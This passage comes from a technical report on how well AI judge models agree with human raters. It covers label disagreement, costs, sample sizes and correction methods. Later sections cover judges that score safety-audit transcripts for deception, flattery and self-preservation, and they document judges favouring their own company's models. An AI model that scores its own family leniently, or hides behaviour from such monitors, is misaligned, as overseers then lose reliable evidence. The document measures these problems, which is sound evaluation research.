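| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Over all items, the judge appears slightly better than a person. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion, because the judge falls well behind on the items where people agree. Part of that gap arises because the researchers selected items on which all five people agreed, which makes the human figure in the second row 1.00. A sixth person would probably not have matched them every time. The comparison over all items favors the judge, because it measures the judge against a majority vote but individual people against each other, and a majority vote contains fewer mistakes.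 A fairer test would compare both the judge and a held-out person with the same majority vote.

Raw agreement is still informative on items where all five people gave the same label. The judge disagreed with them on 11% of these items, and on 20% of those in SNLI, a similar dataset. Some of the judge's verdicts may have been right, but when five people independently give the same answer to a fairly clear question, the judge is more likely to be wrong than they are.

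Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, report a similar pattern in UPHELD, a collection of scripted conversations. Models wrote possible next turns, and five people rated each turn's content, style and reasonableness. The people's average kappa with each other was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. A judge that gave yes/no verdicts agreed with the winning human label at these rates:

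| Human support for the winning label | Judge's agreement with it |
|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% |
| Three or four of five | 80% |
| All five | 93% |

Subasic and colleagues treat human disagreement as a measure of difficulty. The judge may make more mistakes on difficult turns, but the human labels are also less reliable there, so measured agreement would fall even if the judge's accuracy stayed the same. A team that reported only the 93% would avoid most label errors but would be testing the judge on the easiest quarter of the data.

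### More than one defensible answer

Some disputed items have no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking reviewers to select every answer they consider reasonable. A reviewer of the "probably lost" reply could then choose "misleading", "honest" or both. Reviewers usually have to pick one, so those who consider both reasonable break the tie in their own way, and the labels don't show that they would have accepted either.

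Suppose 30% of reviewers consider only "misleading" reasonable, 30% consider only "honest" reasonable, and 40% accept both. Suppose also that the judge's assessments, over many runs, split in the same proportions. When only one label is allowed, reviewers who accept both choose "honest" 80% of the time, while the judge chooses "misleading" in 80% of the runs where it accepts both.

| | Answers "misleading" when forced to choose |
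|---|---|
| People | 30% + (40% × 20%) = 38% |
| Judge | 30% + (40% × 80%) = 62% |

If the company flags any reply rated misleading in more than half of answers, this one would be flagged based on the judge's answers but not the people's. The validation study would record an error even though the judge and the people hold the same views. The study can also miss a real difference, because different views can produce the same forced answers.

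Guerdan and colleagues write the process as

O = F × E × θ

Here θ is the mix of views that reviewers would hold if they worked carefully, E describes how slips change those views, and F describes how people choose when they accept more than one answer. O is the mix of forced answers that researchers see. Many combinations of θ, E and F can produce the same O, so researchers cannot work out which views people hold from forced-choice labels alone. The model also uses the same slip rates for all reviewers on a given item, so it doesn't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

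The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. A judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than one chosen with the multiple-answer method. This gap matters most to a team that thinks multiple-answer ratings describe human opinion better.

### Ways to combine human labels

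Majority vote is the simplest remedy and works well against independent mistakes, but it gives every reviewer equal weight. Suppose one reviewer is 95% accurate and two others are 70% accurate. Their majority is right only 88.9% of the time, so the company would do better to use the first reviewer's labels alone.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's errors without an answer key. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each rater gives each label when each answer is correct. It then uses those rates to revise the probable answers, recalculates the rates, and repeats until the results settle. For a balanced yes/no question with equal error rates on both answers, a rater of accuracy a ends up with a vote of weight

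log [ a / (1 − a) ]

The vote of the reviewer who is 95% accurate has a weight of 2.94, and the other two votes have a weight of 0.85 each, so the more accurate reviewer's label is chosen even when both of the others disagree with it. The method estimates each reviewer's errors on "yes" and "no" items separately, so it can also detect when a reviewer is too lenient.

The standard model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. If apologies mislead both of the weaker reviewers, they will often agree with each other against the expert. With only three raters, the model may then overestimate their accuracy and give the expert less weight. The model also assumes that every item has one true answer, so it counts a minority view as an error.

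Expert adjudication can correct shared mistakes of this kind, because a specialist who knows the company's refund rules can overrule a crowd that doesn't. But the medical experts in Chen, Wen and Zulkernine's study were unanimous on fewer than a fifth of pairs, so a different adjudicator could have produced quite different reference labels. Adjudication suits questions with a checkable answer better than questions of taste or values, where it replaces a divided group's opinions with one person's.

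For those questions, researchers can keep the whole distribution of human answers. If 60% of reviewers call a reply misleading, the best judge reports 60%, and one that reports 95% is overconfident. Elangovan and colleagues propose a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they move apart. Running a judge repeatedly is a poor way to obtain its distribution, though. On the MNLI items where human agreement was close to chance, the judge's answers across runs still agreed at 0.93. A team would probably do better to ask the judge directly what share of people would choose each answer.

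Estimating how reviewers' labels are distributed also takes many labels per item. With five reviewers per item, the standard error on a 60% share is 22 percentage points, and with 50 it is still 7. The distribution also includes mistakes, so if one reviewer in ten dissents, the company can't tell from the count whether that person noticed something the others missed or was careless. Written reasons can help to distinguish the two.

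Tamber and colleagues put such reasons in the prompts of four judges, along with the individual crowd labels for each scenario, and told the judges to treat both as guidance that could be wrong. When the judges saw only the annotations for the other message in the pair, their average kappa with the researchers' labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions. When they also saw the annotations for the message they were judging, it rose to 0.59 and 0.47. The smaller gains better indicate how a judge would do on new messages, which have no annotations of their own.

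In a separate test on new messages, the annotations raised the average kappa for leaks between judges from 0.47 to 0.71. Some of that increase would occur even if the annotations were wrong, because all four judges read the same ones.

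## What human labels cost and how to use fewer of them

Checking a judge against people can take hundreds of labels for each target. The price of a label depends on who gives it and, even more, on how much they have to read.

### Prices and reading times

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts expert labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour, a figure taken from *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025). For *CancerGUIDE*, 13 oncologists read the records of 121 lung cancer patients and traced each case through the official treatment guidelines. A record averaged 54,755 characters and took 46.5 minutes, so each label cost about $390 at $500 an hour. A contractor supplied the labels, so the doctors may have received less than that rate. Even at that price, two oncologists who read the same record agreed on the treatment in only 7 of 11 cases.

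In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) paid far less. Three students each gave 3,600 yes/no labels in about six hours and received a $75 gift card. Each of the 10,800 labels cost about two cents and took about six seconds. The students only had to check whether an answer matched a known correct one, and each question came with 12 answers from the same model.

The oncologists' labels cost about 18,600 times as much as the students'. Hourly pay accounts for a factor of 40 and time for a factor of 465, so a company would save more by using shorter transcripts than by hiring cheaper reviewers.

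Transcripts of AI agents' work can be tens of thousands of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The table gives the estimated time needed to read one such transcript once, assuming 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute, with no time for breaks or notes.

| Transcript length | Reading time | Cost at $12.50 an hour | Cost at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
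| 20,000 tokens | 1 hour | $12.50 | $500 |
| 40,000 tokens | 2 hours | $25 | $1,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 5 hours | $62.50 | $2,500 |

At four characters per token, the same assumptions give 41 minutes for an oncology record, close to the measured 46.5. Agent transcripts could take more or less time, since reviewers can skim repetitive tool output but have to read code slowly. A company could save time by showing reviewers only the messages the judge cites. Reviewers could then catch the judge's false alarms, but they would miss any violation the judge had overlooked.

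### How many labels a bias estimate needs

If a judge is wrong on a share p of transcripts and reviewers label n of them at random, the standard error of the measured error rate is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ]

With an error rate of 10% and 100 labels, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Narrowing it to 8% to 12% takes about 865 labels.

Comparing two targets takes more, because both error rates are uncertain. With n labels for each target, the standard error of the difference is

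√[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ]

Suppose the parcel company's judge is wrong on 10% of target A's transcripts and 15% of target B's. With 100 labels for each, the standard error is 4.7 points, almost as large as the difference itself, and the company would detect the difference only about one time in five. To detect it 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level, the company needs

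n = 7.85 × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (difference)²

= 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 683 labels per target

That is 1,366 labels in total, which would cost $28 at the students' price per label. If each transcript took two hours to read, the labels would cost about $34,000 at the students' hourly rate and $1.4 million at the oncologists'. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many labels.

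The calculation is similar for signed errors, whose variance is the error rate minus the square of the average signed error. If the judge raises false alarms on 5% of each target's transcripts but misses violations in 5% of A's transcripts and 10% of B's, the company needs about 780 labels per target.

### Rare behaviours

When violations are rare, most labels in a random sample go to clean transcripts. If 1% of transcripts contain a violation, a random sample of 200 will contain two on average, and 13% of such samples will contain none. The company can find more violations by labelling a larger share of the transcripts that the judge considers suspicious. Here the judge has scored 10,000 transcripts for signs of deception:

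| Judge's score | Transcripts | Labelled | Violations found | Transcripts each label represents | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 100 | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 150 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Low | 8,000 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Reviewers found violations in 16 of 350 transcripts, or 4.6%, but that figure is higher than the overall rate because suspicious transcripts are over-represented in the sample. Weighting each label by the number of transcripts it represents corrects for this and gives an estimate of 90 violations in 10,000, or 0.9%. In general, a label's weight is one divided by the transcript's chance of being selected, so every transcript must have some chance of being selected.

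The estimate is least reliable in the low-scoring group, where a single violation among the 100 labels would have added 80 to the estimate and nearly doubled it. Finding none is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of almost 3% in that group, or about 240 missed violations. Sampling by score therefore reduces the number of labels needed to check what the judge flags, but showing that the judge misses little still takes many labels.

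### Correcting for known error rates

A few human labels can also correct a large number of judge verdicts. Let sensitivity be the share of real violations that the judge flags and specificity the share of clean transcripts that it passes. The judge's flags are then a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

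true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of target A's transcripts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to AI judges and add a confidence interval. Let t be the true rate and f the flagged rate among N judged transcripts. If the company estimates sensitivity (se) from m₁ violations and specificity (sp) from m₀ clean transcripts, the variance is approximately

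[ f(1 − f)/N + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ ] / (se + sp − 1)²

Judge verdicts are cheap, so N can be large, which makes the first term small. When violations are uncommon, t² is tiny and most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, so most of the labels should go to clean transcripts. For target A, the best split of 200 labels is about 168 clean transcripts and 32 violations. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to find the split.

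In the paper's example, about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points for a judge with error rates of 30% and 10%. But the paper's own formula gives a 13-point interval for 200 labels split equally, and reaching 10 points would take about 360. The example is also favourable because the estimated rate is zero, so the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero.

The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is little better than chance. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.1, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies every sampling error by ten. The formula can also return a negative rate, such as −2.7% if the judge flagged only 3% of transcripts.

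A company creates a more serious problem when it applies one target's error rates to another. Suppose targets A and B both break the rule in 9.3% of transcripts, but B's terse style triggers more false alarms, so the judge's specificity is 0.95 on A and 0.90 on B. The judge flags 12.0% of A's transcripts and 16.5% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 9.3% and 15.4%, which widens the false gap between the targets from 4.5 points to 6.0 because the formula divides the gap by 0.75.

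*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found this effect in practice. When Mistral Large judged engineering answers, its raw verdicts exaggerated the difference between two models, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both exaggerated it further. When Gemma 4 31B was the judge, the raw comparison was accurate, but only because the judge underrated both models by about the same amount. The remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each model, which requires human labels on outputs from each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets error rates vary between groups of outputs, since a judge may do worse on some kinds than on others.

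### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly and subtracts it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it as

estimate = (judge's mean over N unlabelled items) + (mean of human − judge over n labelled items)

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts from target A. Reviewers and the judge both label another 200 transcripts, chosen at random, and the reviewers find that the judge raised nine false alarms and missed four violations. The mean difference, human label minus judge label, is (4 − 9)/200, or −2.5 points, so the corrected estimate of the violation rate is 9.5%.

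The method doesn't assume anything about the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge is poor, the gaps vary more and the interval widens, but the estimate stays unbiased. A very poor judge can even make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. A later version therefore weights the judge's contribution to minimise the variance. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

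The next table compares the methods for target A, using the true rate of 9.3%, the error rates above, 10,000 judged transcripts and 200 random human labels. The last column shows how many human labels would be needed to get the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Bias | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags alone | +2.7 points | 0.3 points | – |
| Human labels alone | none | 2.1 points | 200 |
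| Error-rate correction | almost none | 2.3 points | 158 |
| Prediction-powered inference | none | 1.8 points | 259 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | none | 1.5 points | 358 |

In this case, the error-rate correction gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to learn how the judge errs and not to estimate directly how often target A breaks the rule.

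That is a strength when the labels come from another period. Suppose the company labelled its 200 transcripts last year, when 20% contained violations, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Last year's false alarms and misses would each have made up 4% of transcripts, so they cancelled out and the mean gap was zero. Prediction-powered inference would therefore leave this year's 12% uncorrected, while the error-rate correction would still give 9.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason. The advantage is lost if the target's new style has also changed the judge's error rates.

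Prediction-powered inference therefore needs labels that represent the transcripts under study. If reviewers labelled only flagged transcripts, every disagreement would be a false alarm, the mean gap would be −38 points, and the estimated violation rate would be −26%. Weighting can correct an uneven sample only if unflagged transcripts also had a chance of selection. Using target A's gap to correct target B would leave the false difference of 4.5 points in place. Both methods also treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so they shift the judge's results toward any mistakes the reviewers share.

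### Why a judge rarely more than halves the labels needed

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can save. For yes/no verdicts and a random sample of labels, the most that an unbiased method can do is multiply the effective number of labels by

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Extra judge verdicts cannot raise this limit, because the uncertainty about the judge's own errors shrinks only with more human labels.

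r² is provably at most one half when the judge agrees with people on at least half of the items but no more often than the target succeeds at its task. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The gain is often much smaller. Suppose target B breaks the rule in 50 of 1,000 transcripts and three judges each make 50 errors, so each agrees with the human labels 95% of the time.

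| Missed violations | False alarms | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 25 | 129 |
| 0 | 50 | 190 |

The judge in the top row never flags anything, so it adds no information, yet its agreement rate is as high as that of the judge in the bottom row, which catches every violation. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 95% agreement can be off by 5 points in either direction. So in the worst case, it could reverse the order of two targets almost 10 points apart.

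The limit does not apply if the judge is much more accurate than the target, as can happen when a strong model judges a weak one or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the target could in principle multiply the value of human labels by ten. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, this factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, and raised the factor slightly above two for one moderately weaker model.

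When a behaviour is rare, the limit can apply even to a capable judge. If a target breaks a rule in 1% of transcripts, it "succeeds" in 99%, so the limit applies unless the judge agrees with people on more than 99% of transcripts. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 can save up to 45% of the labels when the violation rate is 9.3%. At a rate of 1%, the same judge can save only 10%, because most of its flags are false alarms.

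These figures assume that reviewers label a random sample. Sampling by judge score can require fewer labels because it directs reviewers to transcripts where violations are likely. But Dorner and colleagues found that at the frontier, once labels were divided among groups of items in this way, adding the judge's verdicts rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than another factor of two.

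### More judges with the same errors

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested whether a panel of judges could replace human labels, using 32 models on three language-inference tasks that have many human labels per item. The paper measured how far the panel's mix of answers was from the human mix, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average. The 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

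The reason is that the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation r, a panel of K is worth

K / [ 1 + (K − 1) × r ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.48, 32 judges are worth two, and no panel of any size is worth more than 2.1. When Li and colleagues scored each answer simply as right or wrong, their 32 judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes.

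*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured bias in judgments of sentiment and toxicity made by panels of two to five models. Panels of two reduced bias, and adding models beyond three helped little. Bias fell further when the panel's members also used different prompts and rating scales.

Choosing judges that make different mistakes also helps, but only slightly. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them, removing strong models that largely duplicated the others. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the added models ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own.

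Taking repeated votes from one judge is even less promising. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The paper attributes the small gains to dependence between the votes. But this judge is a poor illustration because it was wrong more often than right, so a majority of fully independent votes would have been less accurate than a single vote.

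### Choosing which items to label

Metric Match saves labels on a narrower question, which is how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Unell and colleagues use other AI models to find a small sample that is typical in this respect:

1. Several other models score every item, and a program calculates the judge's average correlation with them.
2. The program draws 20 random samples of the size that the company can afford to label.
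3. It repeats the calculation within each sample and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to that of the full set.
4. People label only that sample, and the company reports the judge's correlation with them.

Suppose the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.70 across all transcripts. If it happens to be 0.90 in a sample, that sample is probably unusually easy to judge, so the judge's correlation with people is probably too high there as well.

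Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match with five judges, 15 sets of human ratings and samples of 5 to 50 labels. Compared with random sampling, it reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% and reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. In individual trials, however, it came closer to the true correlation than a random sample did only 54% of the time, and about half the time with 50 labels.

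The paper's largest reported saving is $1,041.67, on a set of medical texts where Metric Match needed 25 labels to match the accuracy of 50 randomly chosen ones. That figure assumes each label takes five minutes at the oncologists' rate of $500 an hour. At the students' rate of two cents a label, needing 25 fewer labels would save about 50 cents.

The method depends on the other models and the human raters finding the same samples unrepresentative. Where they did not, it could do worse than random selection, and a company cannot reliably predict this before collecting labels. Metric Match also beat a version of sampling by judge score, but that version did not weight its results, so this is weak evidence that Metric Match would beat weighted sampling.

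Even an exact correlation would not show whether the judge is harsher on one target than on another. Measuring that difference still requires representative human labels for each target.

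## Tests of judges that score records of AI behaviour

Most research on judge bias tests judges on short answers. In safety testing, however, a judge often reads the record of an automated audit, in which one AI model probes another over many turns.

An audit involves three models: an auditor, the target being tested and a judge. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how this works in the current version of Petri. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph long. For the parcel company, the researcher might tell the auditor to pose as a customer with a lost parcel and see whether the assistant hides the right to a refund. The auditor then invents the customer, writes the target's standing instructions and makes up the results of the target's database look-ups. It talks to the target for up to 30 turns and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Finally,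 the judge scores the whole record on up to 38 traits, such as deception or unprompted flattery.

### Why transcripts are harder to test

An audit judge usually scores one transcript at a time, so there is no order to swap, and a bias appears as a shift in the score. That shift can go undetected when the behaviour is rare. If target B never flatters anyone, a fair judge and a judge that is too lenient about flattery will both give it a 1. Testing for leniency requires transcripts that contain the behaviour, and a random sample may include only a few, which also makes kappa unstable.

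Records of AI behaviour rarely come with correct scores to check a judge against. For example, whether an AI is being deceptive when it says something is "probably lost" depends on what the database returned and what the AI did with that result. The judge has to find both in a very long record.

Edits can also alter the behaviour that the judge is scoring. If the judge scores flattery, an added apology may itself count as flattery. Deleting a passage of the target's reasoning to shorten the transcript could remove the only evidence that the target meant to deceive.

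Even without edits, transcripts from different targets may contain different kinds of evidence. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make audits look more like ordinary use. Their judges could read Claude Sonnet 4.6's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they sometimes saw no reasoning. Even a fair judge will find more signs that a target suspects a test when it can read more of the target's reasoning.

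### Several judges on the same transcripts

The first release of Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) compared judges without using human labels. Five models (GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4) acted as both auditors and judges. Each ran all 111 seed instructions on each of 14 targets, which produced 555 transcripts per target. Each then scored every transcript, which gave 2,775 sets of scores per target.

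When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice in preliminary experiments, the correlation between the two sets of scores (the repeat correlation) was typically 0.75 to 0.85. At 0.80, noise accounts for about a fifth of the variance in single scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Noise also limits agreement between judges. Two judges with repeat correlations of 0.80 cannot be expected to correlate above 0.80 with each other, even if they apply identical standards. Averaging five scores per transcript would raise the repeat correlation from 0.80 to about 0.95.

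Anthropic sees an advantage in some noise in a judge's scores, because a noisy judge is less likely to underrate a whole group of bad transcripts every time. This helps researchers search for examples, since one high score can bring a transcript to their attention. The noise does not remove bias from a target model's average score.

The judges also used the scale differently. o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10, and it underrated worrying transcripts compared with the other judges. Anthropic advises against using o4-mini as the only judge, but notes that the prompt was optimised for Claude Opus 4.1 and that a different prompt might help.

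As a judge, GPT-5 rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its scores for the remaining targets were closer to theirs. Every judge read the same transcripts, so differences in the targets' behaviour cannot explain this. General leniency can't explain it either, because it would have lowered GPT-5's scores for all targets.

This kind of comparison can show that judges treat targets differently, but it can't show which judge is right. Suppose companies P and Q each supply a judge and some targets, and higher scores mean more misalignment:

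| | P's targets | Q's targets |
|---|---|---|
| P's judge | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Q's judge | 2.8 | 3.0 |

P's judge puts its own company's targets 1.0 point below Q's, while Q's judge puts them only 0.2 below. The 0.8-point discrepancy could mean that P's judge is lenient toward its own company's models. But the table would look the same if P's judge were fair and Q's judge were 0.8 points too harsh in general and 0.8 points more lenient toward its own models. It would also fit 0.4 points of favouritism by each. In symbols, if each judge takes b points off its own company's scores,

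b(P) + b(Q) = (2.8 − 3.0) − (2.0 − 3.0) = 0.8

so the comparison measures only the sum. More judges help if some of them are neutral. In the Petri experiment, two of the four judges that disagreed with GPT-5 were Claude models. If those two were unusually harsh on OpenAI's models, GPT-5 would look lenient by comparison. Anthropic describes the evidence of family bias as slight.

Reading the disputed items can show that two judges disagree because they interpret the scoring guide differently. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude graded whether models treated opposing political views even-handedly, and GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's researchers examined the responses and traced this to different readings of the scoring guide. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response merely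 acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude gave more weight to whether both responses had comparable substance.

A common precaution is to average the scores of judges from several companies. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and published no new breakdown by judge and target. Averaging reduces the effect of each judge's favouritism but can still disadvantage models from companies without a judge. Suppose each judge took 0.6 points off the scores of its own company's models, where lower is better. The average for every Claude, Gemini and GPT target would fall by 0.2, so a target from a fourth company, such as Grok 4, would look 0.2 points worse by comparison.

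### Transcripts with human labels

Human labels can show which judge agrees more closely with people, but researchers have labelled few audit transcripts. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a tool that generates many scenarios to test for one behaviour and reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. They hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared the labels with the scores of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75).

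An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r comes from the transformation

z = ½ ln[ (1 + r) / (1 − r) ], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

With 40 transcripts, the interval is 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that both judges track human scores, but weaker evidence that Opus 4.1 is the better judge. Because both scored the same transcripts, the strength of the evidence for a difference depends on how closely they agree with each other. A gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if their scores had a correlation of 0.70, and about 2% of the time if the correlation were 0.85. Opus 4.1 was also the best of 11 judges, so luck has probably raised its figure a little. The test had only three or four transcripts per behaviour, which is too few to show whether a judge is reliable on any single behaviour.

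Two features of the test probably raised the correlations. While developing the tool, Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts in response to mistakes by these same two models, and they acknowledge that this probably helped the models. They also chose transcripts from across the score range. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, a correlation of 0.86 would imply that the judge's errors had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Errors of the same size would give a correlation of about 0.49 on transcripts whose human scores had a standard deviation of only 1 point. The real drop might be smaller, because Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two ends of the scale.

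Bloom tested how consistently judges score the same transcript by having them score three sets of 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on self-preservation and on whether a target's stated reasoning was faithful, and the variation grew with the average score. Such variation can affect a measure that counts scores of 7 or more, because transcripts near the cut-off may be counted in one run and not in another.

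Gupta and colleagues also ran the reverse of an edit test, changing the behaviour and checking that the score changed too. They instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects, and hid those instructions from the judge. Scores clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from the ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often as the altered one. A judge that ignored the behaviour would fail this test, but one that was too lenient toward one company's models could still pass.

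Ahlqvist and colleagues used human labels to choose a version of their judge. They hand-annotated 65 transcripts for signs that the target had voiced suspicion of being tested. A judge that scored one trait per call matched the annotations better than Petri's default, which scores all traits in one call, so they used the single-trait version for this measure. However, the sample included only transcripts that at least one version of the judge had flagged, so the comparison can't reveal signs that every version missed.

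Scoring one trait at a time may not suit every trait. In 2025, Anthropic noticed that extra categories sometimes improved scores for broad traits. Judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned, against the scoring guide, because it contained something else worth reporting. A category such as "disappointing behaviour" let them record it there instead. Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the all-in-one judge for their general "concerning" score, which draws on the other traits. They had no human labels for that score and say that it, like their other remaining measures, relies on unvalidated judgments.

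The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were averaged, and averaging can hide sharp disagreements. For example, a 2 and an 8 average to 5, which reflects neither judge's verdict. One trait they scored was whether a target had put a user's wishes above its standing instructions. In one set of audits of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 transcripts a score of 5 or more for this trait, while Opus 5 never went above 4. Opus 5 typically rated the target's behaviour in those transcripts as admirable.

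### Hiding the target's identity

Some researchers remove the targets' names and then measure how much family bias remains. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate over job offers, prices and licences. Judges counted each side's lies and rated its reputation. Lies are easier to check here than in most audits because the judges also read each side's private instructions, which state facts such as its real budget.

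Eight judges scored the same transcripts without seeing which models had taken part. The analysis used a regression like those for self-preference:

score = negotiator in this transcript + judge + F × (judge and negotiator from the same company)

F measures how a judge scores its own company's models relative to the other judges.

| Judges from | Extra lies per message counted for own company's models | Extra reputation points out of 100 |
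|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.063 | +1.3 |
| xAI (Grok) | −0.078 | +0.2 |
| Google | +0.005 (not significant) | +1.0 |
| Anthropic | −0.034 | −1.3 |

Zhu and colleagues consider these effects small. When they removed all same-company scores, no model moved more than two places in the ranking. However, that check used the whole panel of judges, while the published lie rates come from GPT-5 alone. Those rates are 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's judges count about six more lies per 100 messages for OpenAI's models than the other judges do, and subtracting that difference from GPT-5.2's rate would put it below Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

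Two people also scored 96 of the transcripts. Their scores had a correlation of 0.64 for lies and 0.76 for reputation. GPT-5's lie counts had a correlation of 0.755 with the average of the two people, and GPT-5.2's reputation scores had one of 0.726. Because an average of two people is less noisy than one person's score, a third, equally good annotator would be expected to have a correlation with it of

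r / √[ (1 + r)/2 ]

which is 0.71 for lies and 0.81 for reputation. By this standard, GPT-5 counted lies about as well as a person, and GPT-5.2 was somewhat worse than a person at judging reputation. Skill at one task did not guarantee skill at the other. Claude Opus 4.5 had a correlation of 0.69 with people on reputation but only 0.25 on lies.

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, hid more clues to the models' identities. They removed model and company names from the text, replaced folder names with codes, and withheld the cost per token, which could have identified the company. Nine models each carried out 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three judges each read a digest of every run and opened the files it had produced. The 4,806 assessments cost $997, or about 21 cents each.

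Their measure of self-preference compares two gaps:

self-preference = (judge's score for its own model − its average for the other models) − (the same gap according to the other judges)

After allowing for how strictly each judge scored the other models, Grok 4.5 favoured itself by 0.11 points on a ten-point scale and GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 0.83. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge. It scored the other eight models about 1.0 point lower than its fellow judges did, but scored itself only 0.2 points lower. The effect was large enough to decide first place. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points in the combined scores, but both of the other judges put Claude Opus 5 first.

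GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and Claude Opus 5 only 6.40, while the other two judges rated the two models about equally, at just over 8. This gap doesn't fit the explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol is a strict judge that deducts more from weak work and therefore less from its own good work. Self-preference is still about 0.7 when Claude Opus 5 is left out of the calculation, so that model's low score explains only part of the effect.

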